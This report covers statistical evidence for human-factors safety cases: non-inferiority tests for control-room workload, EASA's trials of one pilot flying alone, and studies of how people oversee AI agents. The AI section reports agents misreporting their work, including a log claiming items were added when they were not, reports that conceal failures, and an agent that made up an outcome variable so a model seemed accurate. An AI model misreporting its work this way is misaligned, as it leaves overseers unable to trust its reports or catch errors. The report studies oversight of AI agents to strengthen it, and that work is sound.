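If workload rose by an average of 8 points, the applicant could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 19.5. If the new design really raised workload by 10 points, the test would fail to detect the rise about 58% of the time.

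With four crews, even a rise of 23 points would not be statistically significant. An applicant that relies on this test is therefore more likely to get the result it wants if it uses fewer crews.

In the workshop paper, O'Hara notes that validation teams usually rely on traditional statistics, which guard against finding false differences but are more likely to miss real ones. O'Hara quotes Wickens's complaint that users suffer when this caution keeps a better system from them. When the new system is worse, the same caution favours the applicant and leaves users with the risk. O'Hara also mentions a 1999 proposal by Snow and colleagues to test whether a new design is practically equivalent to the old one. They borrowed the approach from bioequivalence testing in drug research, which checks whether two versions of a medicine behave alike in the body.

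### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the applicant. It starts by assuming that the new design is unacceptably worse, and the applicant has to produce enough evidence to reject that assumption. Before collecting any data, the applicant states the largest acceptable rise in workload, Δ. The new design passes if

d̄ + t × s/√n < Δ

where d̄ is the average rise across crews, s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of crews, and t is the value that gives a one-sided 95% confidence bound for that number of crews. The left-hand side is the highest average rise that is still reasonably compatible with the data.

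With nine crews, t is 1.86, so the margin for uncertainty is 1.86 × 15/√9 = 9.3 points. If the largest acceptable rise is 10 points, the observed average rise must be below 0.7 points. The 8-point rise that passed as "no significant difference" would fail because its upper bound is 17.3 points.

The table shows how the result depends on the number of crews. The last column assumes that the true standard deviation is 15 and that the differences follow a bell curve.

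| Crews | t | Margin for uncertainty | Observed average rise must be below | Chance of passing if the designs are equally demanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.31 | 67.0 | −57.0 | 13% |
| 4 | 2.35 | 17.7 | −7.7 | 27% |
| 9 | 1.86 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 57% |
| 16 | 1.75 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 82% |
| 25 | 1.71 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 94% |

With nine crews, a new design that is no more demanding than the old one has only a slightly better than even chance of passing. The applicant therefore has a reason to test more crews, whereas under the ordinary test it has a reason to test fewer.

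The test is valid only if the comparison is fair. Half the crews should use the new design first and half the old one, so that practice favours neither. The old design must also be acceptable for the work the new one will involve.

Lower workload can also be a problem. The NRC wants workload levels that "balance vigilance and personnel burden". An applicant worried about boredom could run an equivalence test, which applies the same requirement to decreases in workload as to increases. With nine crews and a limit of 10 points either way, the observed average change would have to be between −0.7 and 0.7 points to pass.

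### How many crews to test

O'Hara points out that the NRC's guidance does not specify a number of crews. A single plant has only a few, and operators who helped with the design cannot take part. Each additional crew costs money and takes up simulator time. A company with a standard design has more choice, because it can recruit crews from several utilities.

NuScale's *Human Factors Engineering Verification and Validation Implementation Plan* (2024) requires at least two crews for each scenario. The team investigates every case in which a crew misses a performance measure. NuScale considers it impractical to draw conclusions from the performance of the population or from deviations from a norm, because there are many scenarios and each crew tends to develop its own strategy. The team also looks for wider patterns when two or more crews have general problems in an area such as mental workload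 or situation awareness, so in a test with only two crews, both must have such problems to prompt this search.

Investigating individual failures is a good way to find faults in a design, and even one crew can reveal a serious fault. But it cannot show that average workload has stayed within 10 points of a benchmark, and two crews are far too few to show that, as the table indicates. NuScale also relies on its design team's expert judgement to set a margin of error for the difference between test and real performance. That may be unavoidable with so few crews, but the designers have an interest in keeping the margin small.

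Running more scenarios with the same crews helps only a little. Suppose the standard deviation of 15 combines lasting differences in how crews respond to the new design (a standard deviation of 12) with chance variation between scenarios (9), so that √(12² + 9²) = 15. If each crew completes four scenarios under each design, the chance variation halves to 4.5 and the total falls to √(12² + 4.5²) = 12.8. With nine crews, the observed rise must then be below 2.1 points instead of 0.7. Even with unlimited scenarios, it would have to be below 2.6.

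### What justifies ten points

The usefulness of the non-inferiority test depends on how well Δ is chosen. An applicant who set Δ at 20 points instead of 10 could pass with nine crews and an observed rise of 10.6 points.

A 10-point rise on the raw NASA-TLX can reflect a large change in an operator's job. For example, the average rises by 10 if time pressure goes from 30 to 90 and the other five ratings stay the same. In Hart and Staveland's simulated process, each 10-point rise in workload was associated with a loss of about 190 of the 700 performance points, assuming a straight-line relationship. That result applies to one laboratory task, but it shows why an applicant cannot assume that a 10-point rise is harmless.

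The applicant could justify the limit better by increasing the number of events per hour in the old control room and recording the workload score at which crews begin to detect failures late. If detection remains good until workload is 20 points above its usual level, a limit of 10 leaves some room for error. If detection gets worse after a rise of 5 points, a limit of 10 is too high. This approach assumes that a given rise in workload has the same effect on detection in both control rooms, which fails if the new design raises workload in a different way, for example by hiding information instead of adding tasks.

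Small increases can also accumulate. If a plant replaces its control room three times, and each new design is allowed to be 10 points more demanding than the last, workload could rise by 30 points without any design failing. The applicant should compare each new design with the original benchmark, or with a fixed limit based on it.

### The overloaded operator behind an acceptable average

Average workload can stay the same while one person's job becomes unmanageable. Suppose all three members of a crew rate their workload at 50 with the old design, then at 30, 35 and 85 with the new one. The crew's average is 50 with both designs. If every crew shows the same pattern, the new design passes the non-inferiority test with an average rise of zero, however many crews the applicant tests.

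The applicant can avoid this by testing each role separately and requiring the design to pass for all of them. Running three tests does not make a false approval more likely, because a design that fails any one of them is rejected. If the overloaded role differs between crews, the applicant can compare each crew's highest rating under the two designs.

Rare cases of overload may not appear in the test. If a new design would overload 5% of operators, and operators' results are independent, a test of nine three-person crews has a 75% chance of including at least one overloaded operator, compared with 26% for a test of two such crews.

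When one operator gives a very high rating, the applicant should find out whether colleagues made up for it and whether they could do so on every shift. This is a good reason to include crews of the minimum permitted size, as the NRC recommends. At the NEA workshop, Cecilia De la Garza of the French utility EDF said its human reliability experts also consider rare behaviour if it could seriously affect safety, and ask what it would lead to in other situations.

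A pharmacist may have no colleague to take over. The drug company's average of 38 could come from nineteen pharmacists who rated their workload at 35 and one who rated it at 95. An assessor should ask for all twenty ratings and the number of wrong doses approved by the pharmacist with the highest rating.

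## A worked case: European trials of airliners with one pilot at the controls

Large airliners need at least two pilots, and many long-haul flights carry extra ones so that everyone can rest. Aircraft manufacturers had approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. From 2022 to 2025, EASA ran a study in which researchers used workload and awareness ratings to help test the claim that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. EASA says the study "aims to support and develop the safety case".

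### The plan and the trial

In *Detailed Research and Test Activity Plan*, Buch (2023) predicted that flying alone would worsen workload, situation awareness, error rates and decisions. For comparison, each crew was to fly one scenario with both pilots on duty and another with one pilot resting. Buch planned to assess situation awareness by reviewing a video of the flight with the crew, because self-ratings have low sensitivity.

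The trial took place in September 2024 in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports that nine crews flew two scenarios, with one pilot resting in both. The trial therefore had no two-pilot flights as a baseline. The researchers recorded video and collected self-ratings of awareness.

The captain always took the resting role while the other pilot flew alone. Captains waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar rather than sleeping. They returned to the cockpit within about three minutes of the lone pilot's call. The procedure barred them from taking any action or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

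In the medical scenario, a passenger fell ill off Portugal on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew called the cockpit four times over 25 minutes, as the passenger became dizzy, lost consciousness, recovered and then became critically ill. Meanwhile, bad weather closed Lisbon, the most likely airport for a diversion. The lone pilot had to decide when to call the captain back. Four pilots did so after the first or second call from the cabin, and five after the last.

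In the failure scenario, one of the aircraft's two hydraulic systems overheated at the start of an Atlantic crossing. The procedure required the lone pilot to call the captain. The other system failed as the captain sat down, and the lone pilot had to deal with the double failure because the captain was not yet allowed to help.

After each scenario, the pilots completed the raw NASA-TLX and the ten-question SART, rating each item from 0 to 10. Lone pilots rated the first phase, which lasted until the captain was due back on duty, separately from the rest of the scenario.

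### What the workload ratings covered

Many captains started helping before the 15 minutes were up, by calculating landing distances, entering data or joining in decisions. The researchers had decided in advance not to stop them. The table shows how lone pilots rated mental demand in the first phase and whether the captain helped early (Crew 6 cancelled).

| Crew | Medical: mental demand | Medical: early help | Failure: mental demand | Failure: early help |
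|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.2 | Yes | 10 | No |
| 5 | 6 | No | 0 | Yes |
| 7 | 8.5 | No | 8.1 | No |
| 8 | 5.2 | No | 7.9 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | No | 0 | Yes |
| 10 | 3 | Yes | 8 | No |

The median workload rating was 3 in the medical scenario, and Niedermeier and Buch concluded that workload was not a problem for most crews. The median was 7.9 in the failure scenario. They counted three lone pilots with ratings between 8 and 10 who were approaching or reaching their limits, and a fourth gave a rating of exactly 8.

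The ratings were higher where captains kept to the rule. In the failure scenario, the three lone pilots without early help gave ratings of 8, 8.1 and 10, while only one of the six with early help gave a rating above 7.9. In the medical scenario, the median was 5.6 without early help and 3 with it. These groups are tiny and differ in other ways, such as how soon the pilot called the captain. But the ratings are consistent with early help reducing the workload, so the overall medians probably understate the load on a pilot whose captain keeps to the rule.

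Captains may help early on real flights too, but they would have just woken up. A safety case that relies on this help would have to show that a groggy captain can safely calculate landing distances and choose an airport. This trial could not test that because its captains had been awake all along.

The timing of the call for help also affected the ratings. In the medical scenario, median mental demand rose from 3 to 4 after the captain returned to duty, although two people were now sharing the work. Crew 1's lone pilot called the captain early and rated mental demand at 2 for the first phase and 8 for the second, which included most of the difficult decisions. Low ratings for flying alone may partly mean that pilots called for help before the work became hard. This would be reassuring if pilots did the same on real flights, but some said they would probably wait longer. Waking a captain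 unnecessarily is awkward, and cutting short the captain's break could disrupt the rest of the flight.

Crew 9's lone pilot rated his workload at or near zero in both scenarios. For the second phase of the failure scenario, he rated mental demand at 0 while the captain beside him rated it at 6.9. They had different jobs, but managing a double hydraulic failure is unlikely to have taken no thought. The same pilot rated his performance at 10 in three phases and at 0 in the other, which Niedermeier and Buch think was a mistake. In this trial, a high number meant good performance, the reverse of the usual NASA-TLX, so a pilot who knew the usual form could easily have made that mistake.

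Niedermeier and Buch did not calculate overall workload scores. Reversing the performance ratings and converting all ratings to a 100-point scale gives the lone pilots a first-phase average of 31 in the medical scenario and 48 in the failure scenario. The individual scores behind the average of 48 range from almost 0 to about 76, so that average reflects the experience of very few pilots.

### Why the returning captains scored higher on awareness

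Captains who had been out of the cockpit rated their own situation awareness higher than the pilots who had stayed rated theirs. For the first phase, the typical SART score in the medical scenario was 49.6 for captains and 39.0 for lone pilots. In the failure scenario, the scores were 46.9 and 32.8. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they took the scores as a sign that captains caught up quickly. Most captains said the aircraft's status displays had made this easy.

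Another explanation is that the captains had little to do at first, and low demand raises a SART score. This fits the failure scenario, in which the captains' typical score fell to 38.6 once they were back on duty. Some captains also said they had missed the first alarm and did not know what their colleague had already done. A quiz on those events would have better tested whether they had caught up.

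The published SART scale is also inconsistent. Niedermeier and Buch say they used the median rating within each of SART's three groups of questions. With ratings from 0 to 10, medians could only produce scores between −10 and 20, but most of the scores they report are far higher. Their stated maximum of 70 matches a total based on sums, with 30 for understanding, 40 for supply and nothing subtracted for demand. The minimum would then be −30, but they give it as 4, which is the score for answering 1 to every question. A score of 14 therefore looks close to the bottom of the published scale, although it is just below the middle of the range from −30 to 70. The comparison between captains and lone pilots still holds if the researchers calculated every score the same way.

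### What the video and the decisions revealed

The lone pilot of Crew 5 chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He realised his mistake while briefing the captain, and the crew went to Faro instead.

The final chapter of Niedermeier and Buch's report attributes this error to Crew 7, but the earlier chapters and the list of diversions attribute it to Crew 5. Crew 5 is almost certainly right, because the final chapter also says that the pilot had the lowest awareness score of the lone pilots, and that score belongs to Crew 5. If Crew 7's pilot had made the error, it would look like a result of overload, because that pilot rated mental demand at 8.5, the highest in that phase. Crew 5's pilot rated mental demand at 6 and his own performance at 7 out of 10.

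His low SART score of 20 may not mean that the questionnaire detected the problem, because he filled it in after the flight, when he already knew about his mistake. His score for the second phase, during which he discovered it, was even lower, at 14.1. The low scores could reflect what he learned afterwards instead of how he felt when he chose Lisbon.

The captain of Crew 1 also chose Lisbon at first, having missed an official notice about the airport. For his time back on duty, he rated mental demand at 0.1 and his performance at 10.

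In the failure scenario, one pilot flying alone accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure, and switched it back on when an alarm sounded. Three crews omitted the thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft after landing, from their landing calculations. This ruled out the nearest airports and meant about an hour's extra flying to London, even though the cockpit display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the omission was deliberate. Their table of final decisions lists London for only two crews. One was Crew 9, whose lone pilot had rated his workload at almost zero and his performance at 10.

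Niedermeier and Buch say that nine crews are too few for statistical conclusions and that they wanted to identify hazards, not estimate how often they would occur. One of the nine lone pilots diverted to a closed airport, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to almost 50%. Niedermeier and Buch describe the awareness ratings as "not completely meaningful". They also note that the A350 is highly automated, and several pilots said the failure would have been much harder to handle in an older aircraft type.

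### The trial with real sleep

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia" and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a second trial, in which the resting pilots did sleep. Recruitment was difficult, partly because the topic is politically sensitive among pilots, and only five crews took part. They began flying an A320 simulator at six in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average. This time the captain flew alone while the other pilot rested. In two crews, the rest lasted the full two and a half hours. In the other three, the researchers cut it short after 67 minutes by announcing that the destination airport had closed. All five crews later had to deal with an engine fire.

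Every half hour, the lone pilots rated their workload from 1 to 5, their sleepiness from 1 to 9 and their boredom from 1 to 7. Ninety minutes into the longer rest period, both captains gave workload the lowest possible rating, but their sleepiness averaged 8.5 and their boredom 6. A safety case that cited only workload would have presented this as the easiest part of the flight. The report's conclusion states that workload was higher while captains flew alone than before or after, but its summary and the ratings indicate it was lower.

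Crews with a newly woken pilot were almost as fast as the others at the urgent steps in fighting the fire. They released the first extinguisher after an average of 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0 for the others. But one of the three newly woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, and the captain did both jobs. The average time does not show that this crew had only one working pilot, which may be the most important result of the trial.

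### The evidence behind the conclusion

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, June 2025) concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), in which one pilot rests during cruise flight. In its summary, EASA says that equivalence "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits and within the limits of the research. The burden of proof was on the claim of equivalence, and the evidence did not meet it, but the study did not prove that flying alone is more dangerous.

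EASA lists five main areas of concern, each of which rests on different evidence.

| Concern | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Detecting that a pilot is incapacitated | In an earlier simulation, colleagues noticed subtle incapacitation after 90 seconds on average; current sensors are less reliable than a colleague |
| Fatigue and drowsiness | Four of the five lone pilots in the sleep trial reported high fatigue; many pilots in a survey had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so |
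| Sleep inertia | Published research shows effects for up to 35 minutes after waking |
| Cross-checks | The researchers found no technology or procedure that could fully replace a second pilot's checks |
| Physical needs | Healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours, and a rest period could last two and a half |

The NASA-TLX and SART scores contributed little to this conclusion. Zon and Roelen mention that workload became high for some pilots in the failure scenario, but they say researchers still need to show that workload and awareness would be acceptable in several kinds of emergency. Self-reports did matter for fatigue, where pilots described a hazard directly.

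The diversion to Lisbon had more influence than any score from the A350 trial. Zon and Roelen cite it repeatedly as an example of how vulnerable a single pilot's decisions are. It supports the concern about cross-checks because it shows that an error can last until someone else is there to discuss the decision. Without two-pilot flights for comparison, it cannot show how much more often lone pilots make such errors.

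The conclusion did not depend on precise scores, because a claim of equivalence fails if even one important safeguard is lost without a replacement. Better scores could not have established equivalence either, because the A350 trial had neither the two-pilot baseline nor the limit on acceptable deterioration that a non-inferiority test requires. Even a convincing workload result would not have shown that anyone would notice if the lone pilot fell unconscious.

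Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing to fill these gaps, so the safety case for a future cockpit might be stronger. EASA now intends to focus on developing and evaluating such technology in aircraft that still have two pilots. A manufacturer could then compare an incapacitation detector with the second pilot in the same cockpit, who could take over if the detector failed.

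## Evidence about people who oversee AI systems

In the European trials, a simulator recorded everything the aircraft did, so researchers could tell when a pilot had made a mistake. Companies that test people who oversee AI agents often have no such record. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files, running commands or filling in web forms. Its overseer may watch the work, approve individual steps or check the result afterwards. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also tried to prevent errors by setting controls in advance and planning the work with the agent.

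### What differs from a cockpit or control room

An agent's task may have no single correct result, unlike a check on whether a backup pump has started. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve people use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted to calculate the saving differently. Others changed their goals once they saw what the agent had found. Researchers can count missed errors in such tasks only if they decide in advance what an error is.

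The total number of errors an agent made may be unknown. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced the corrections made during three live experiments that a scientist ran with a team of AI agents. The scientist detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' known errors. These figures exclude any errors that both the scientist and the agents overlooked.

An AI system also changes faster than a control room does. A developer can replace the model behind an agent within months, and the new model may make different mistakes from the ones overseers have learned to look for. A detection rate measured on the old model's mistakes may then no longer apply.

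Overseers also learn what happened largely from the agent's own account. In the browser study, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents can also give reports that conceal failures. An overseer who relies on an incomplete summary can remember all of it without knowing that the work is unfinished. Pilots can get false readings too, but they can usually check them against a second instrument.

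Mitchell and colleagues write that AI agents generate information faster than people can review it, and that the overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished. They argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, so it gives a company a reason to test for this decline but doesn't estimate its size.

### Experiments that counted missed errors

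Few recent experiments have measured workload, situation awareness or trust and also counted the errors people missed. Their results give little support for using these scores to predict how well people detect errors.

The most informative experiment is by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. For example, one program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from customers' bills. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could find the refund defect by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the total was not zero.

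Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was also not a useful sign of which defects were hard to find. They caught the easiest defect 75% of the time and the hardest 8% of the time, but their average confidence was 4.5 in one task and 4.1 in the other.

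Ratings of how thoroughly people had checked the agent's work were more useful, averaging 4.14 for defects that participants caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, for the one they caught. But people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who generally gave low ones. A fall in one reviewer's ratings could therefore be worth investigating, but a single pass mark for all reviewers would mean little. Finding a defect may also have made people feel more thorough, since they gave the ratings afterwards.

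Participants completed the NASA-TLX after every task, but the paper doesn't report the results, so it cannot show whether workload was related to catching defects. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

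In 65 of the 71 cases where people missed the defect, they had done more than run the compulsory checks. But in 23 cases the extra checks were only general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, a test exposed the defect but the person did not realise what the result meant. Counting how often reviewers ran tests would not have revealed either problem.

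*Task-State Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 37 people supervised an agent working across several applications. Each person used an ordinary chat window in one condition and a control panel in the other. The panel showed the state of the task and let them pause or undo the agent's work. Average trust was 5.54 out of 7 with the panel and 4.36 with the chat window. Average workload on the NASA-TLX was 29.8 with the panel and 39.1 with the chat window, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .09). But participants intervened correctly at the critical moment in 12 of 35 cases with each interface.

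The researchers replayed the same recorded agent runs in both conditions, and they take the equal results as a sign that neither interface offered easier opportunities to intervene. Oddly, though, by the end of the trials 18 people had succeeded only with the panel, 18 only with the chat window, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both. The assignment of tasks or the scoring probably influenced who succeeded, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the panel helps people to intervene. It does show that trust can rise by more than a point without any measured improvement in what people do.

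The same experiment included questions with checkable answers, similar to those in SAGAT. People answered 85% of them correctly with the panel and 73% with the chat window, but only eight people answered questions in both conditions. Their confidence was about 70% with either interface.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) also found that trust was unrelated to the quality of the work. Twenty professionals had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, with help from a coding agent. The data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up that outcome from the same information it then used for prediction, so the model seemed about 90% accurate but had learned nothing about real departures. Eleven of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model had this flaw in their work.

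Participants who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their results afterwards (rank correlation .68). They also tended to report less workload on four NASA-TLX items (−.39), although that could be chance. Their work was no more complete or valid. With only 17 pieces of work to grade for validity, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. Still, it gives a company no reason to treat high trust or low workload as a sign of good review.

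Ma and colleagues also asked what participants knew about their own models, such as which information the predictions used. Experts in data science scored 51% on average and novices 22%. Participants who understood their models better finished less of the task (30% compared with 76%). Their work was more valid (62% compared with 51%), but that difference could be due to chance. If a company judges reviewers by how much work they finish, it may favour people who understand less of what they approve.

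Higher confidence can accompany a mistake. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve people to judge whether an agent's answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. A new display listed each task's requirements and marked those the agent appeared to have met. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The ticks on the new display relied on the agent's account being true, so a requirement could have a green tick even though the agent had not met it.

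In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read AI reasoning that contained deliberate flaws, and those who reported more trust and agreement detected fewer of the flaws. However, they were rating the same reasoning they had just examined, so noticing a flaw could have lowered their trust. The result does not show that a trust score collected before a shift would predict which errors a reviewer will miss.

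### Workload and awareness without error counts

Other studies measured how demanding it is to work with AI but did not test whether people caught its mistakes. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read short programs with and without an AI assistant. The students wore a small motor that vibrated every three to five seconds, and pressed a button each time they felt it. They responded 11.2% more slowly when they had the assistant, a sign of higher workload, but their NASA-TLX scores did not change.

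The two measures covered different periods, which may explain part of the disagreement. Students completed the NASA-TLX after a quiz they took without the assistant, so their ratings may have reflected the quiz more than the reading. But they were still 6.9% slower during the quiz when they had used the assistant beforehand. Quiz scores were high in both conditions, so the study cannot show whether the extra load harmed understanding.

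*AgentStepper* (2026) found lower workload ratings among developers who used a new tool to examine how coding agents had gone wrong. The largest differences were in frustration and in how successful people felt. The researchers left out the physical demand scale, which changes the average, so a company has to use the same five scales to compare its own score with theirs.

Studies often use even weaker measures of awareness. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people supervising several coding agents at once, participants rated their own awareness of what the agents were doing. These ratings have the same weakness as SART, because a person who has not noticed that an agent is stuck has no reason to give a low rating.

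### Simulated workload scores

Developers can now ask an AI model to predict what people would answer on the NASA-TLX. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) compared such predictions with ratings from 162 people who wrote emails, shopped on a website or solved a mystery with a chatbot. Each task had an ordinary version and two harder ones. The model predicted best when the researchers told it to imagine being a human and had it do the task before rating it. Its ratings then correlated with people's average ratings at up to .83.

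This correlation is less impressive than it looks because Kuo and colleagues calculated it from 54 averages, which covered six NASA-TLX scales in each version of the task. A model can get a high correlation partly by rating the physical effort of typing an email as low and the mental effort as higher, even if its ratings don't show how demanding one email task is compared with another.

The model's overall workload scores were sometimes far from what people reported. For the ordinary email task, people averaged 48 out of 100 and the model predicted 9.5. For the website task, both figures were 20, but the model put the two harder versions in the wrong order. People found the website harder when it hid product names and descriptions, while the model predicted more workload for the version with extra rules for ordering and signing up. The model also reversed the order of the two harder email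 tasks, although people's ratings of those two were too close to distinguish reliably.

Adjusting the predictions to match human scores reduced the errors, but the researchers tested the adjustment on the same data they had used to make it. The adjustment would also require human ratings for each new kind of task. Kuo and colleagues present the method as a way to improve designs before testing them on people, not as a replacement for those tests. In a safety case, a company could use a simulated score to explain why it chose one prototype over another. The score cannot support a claim that overseers had an acceptable workload, because it was not measured on people doing the work.

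### SAGAT questions for the overseer of a coding agent

SAGAT can be adapted to AI agents, and a software agent is easier to freeze than a car or a plane. Studies with robots provide a model. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), researchers paused a robot at three points, blanked the participant's headset and asked three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), researchers had 66 people supervise simulated ground vehicles, paused the simulation five times and asked about perception, comprehension and projection.

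Suppose a coding agent is moving a shop's customer accounts to a new database. It has copied the accounts and run the supplied tests, but it has failed to copy the refunds. It now asks for approval to delete the old database. The researchers pause the agent, hide the screen and ask the overseer one question at each level of situation awareness.

| Level | Question | How researchers check the answer |
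|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which files and databases has the agent changed so far? | Compare a copy of the whole system from before the task with one from the moment of the pause |
| Comprehension | Which of these four requirements would the tests have caught if the agent had got them wrong? | Break each requirement on purpose in a copy of the code and see whether the tests fail |
| Projection | If you approve the next command, which customer records will be lost for good? | Run the command in a copy of the system and try to recover the records |

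An overseer who says that no records will be lost has probably assumed that if the tests pass, the copy is complete, and this misunderstanding would lead to approval.

Researchers should not take the correct answers from the agent's summary, because the questions would then test only whether the overseer had read it. They need a test system that records every change independently of the agent. They should also avoid asking what the agent intends to do, since Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. It is easier to check an answer about what one pending command would do. A question about the next ten steps would have no single correct answer if the agent can proceed in different ways, although researchers could run many copies and record how often each outcome occurs.

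Three questions per pause illustrate the method but are too few to score a person reliably. A company would need several pauses and a wider set of questions drawn from an analysis of the overseer's job. If overseers normally have time to look things up before approving a command, SPAM's timed questions with the screen visible may suit the job better. The questions could also prompt people to check for missing refunds, so the company should measure detection with reviewers who have not answered them. The company would still have to show that people who answer better stop more harmful commands.

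### What European law asks for

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept what a machine suggests) and interpret the system's outputs. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse those outputs.

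The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until supporting standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Guides written before the change may give the wrong date, so a company should take its deadline from the current amended version of the Act.

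Article 14 does not name the NASA-TLX, SAGAT or the TIAS, and it sets no minimum detection rate. Technical standards can name an instrument without setting a safe score. White and colleagues' vibration task follows ISO 17488, an international standard for measuring the load on drivers. The standard includes rules for scoring the task, such as not counting a response within a tenth of a second. A company that follows it can show that it ran the task properly, but still has to explain why a reviewer who responds 11% more slowly can oversee an AI system.

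Mitchell and colleagues object that rules on oversight barely address whether people can realistically do what the rules require at each decision. Scores could partly answer this question. SAGAT questions could test whether overseers interpret outputs correctly, and over-reliance rates could show whether they resist automation bias. Both would be much better evidence than a trust questionnaire.

### Testing the claim that reviewers stop 90% of harmful actions

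If the coding agent's developer wants to claim that "reviewers stop at least 90% of harmful actions", the main evidence should be a trial with seeded errors. In this trial, the developer inserts harmful actions among the agent's ordinary requests and counts how many the reviewers reject before they take effect.

People who notice a problem do not always correct it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed scores that AI agents had given to teaching videos. When researchers planted scores that were wrong by two, three or four points, the experts detected 29%, 41% and 55% of them respectively, but rarely changed their own ratings. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people also recognised four defects without successfully fixing them. The developer should count such cases as misses if the harmful action would still have gone ahead.

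If reviewers stop 90% of harmful actions, the chance that they stop all of n independent ones is 0.9 to the power n, which is 5.2% for 28 actions and 4.7% for 29. A trial with 29 independent cases and no misses therefore supports the claim that reviewers stop more than 90% of harmful actions at 95% confidence, because this result would occur less than 5% of the time if the true rate were 90% or lower.

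The developer can allow for some misses by planning a larger trial. The last two columns show how likely reviewers are to pass if they are better than the claim requires.

| Misses allowed | Independent cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |

The developer has to choose the row before the trial. Suppose it runs 29 cases, sees one miss, and then adds 17 more to reach the 46 in the second row. Reviewers with a true rate of 90% would pass this flexible test about 7% of the time, so passing it no longer supports the claim at 95% confidence.

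### Why repeated cases count for less

The calculation assumes that one case's result does not help predict another's, which is often false when the same reviewer handles several cases. Suppose 80% of reviewers stop every harmful action and the other 20% stop only half. The overall rate is 90%, so a trial should pass less than 5% of the time. The table shows how often a trial of 30 cases would have no misses.

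| Reviewers | Cases each | Chance of no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 6 | 33% |
| 1 | 30 | 80% |

A small group of reviewers may not include any of the weak ones, and giving each person more cases does not solve this. With this mix of reviewers, the developer would need at least 16 people if each handled three cases, and still at least 14 if each handled six.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, using one of four displays. The researchers recorded approvals of both unsafe and legitimate requests, along with comprehension, workload and how well confidence matched accuracy. This is a good set of measures for a safety case, but the 960 decisions provide less information than they would if each had come from a different person, so an analysis has to take account of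 who made each one.

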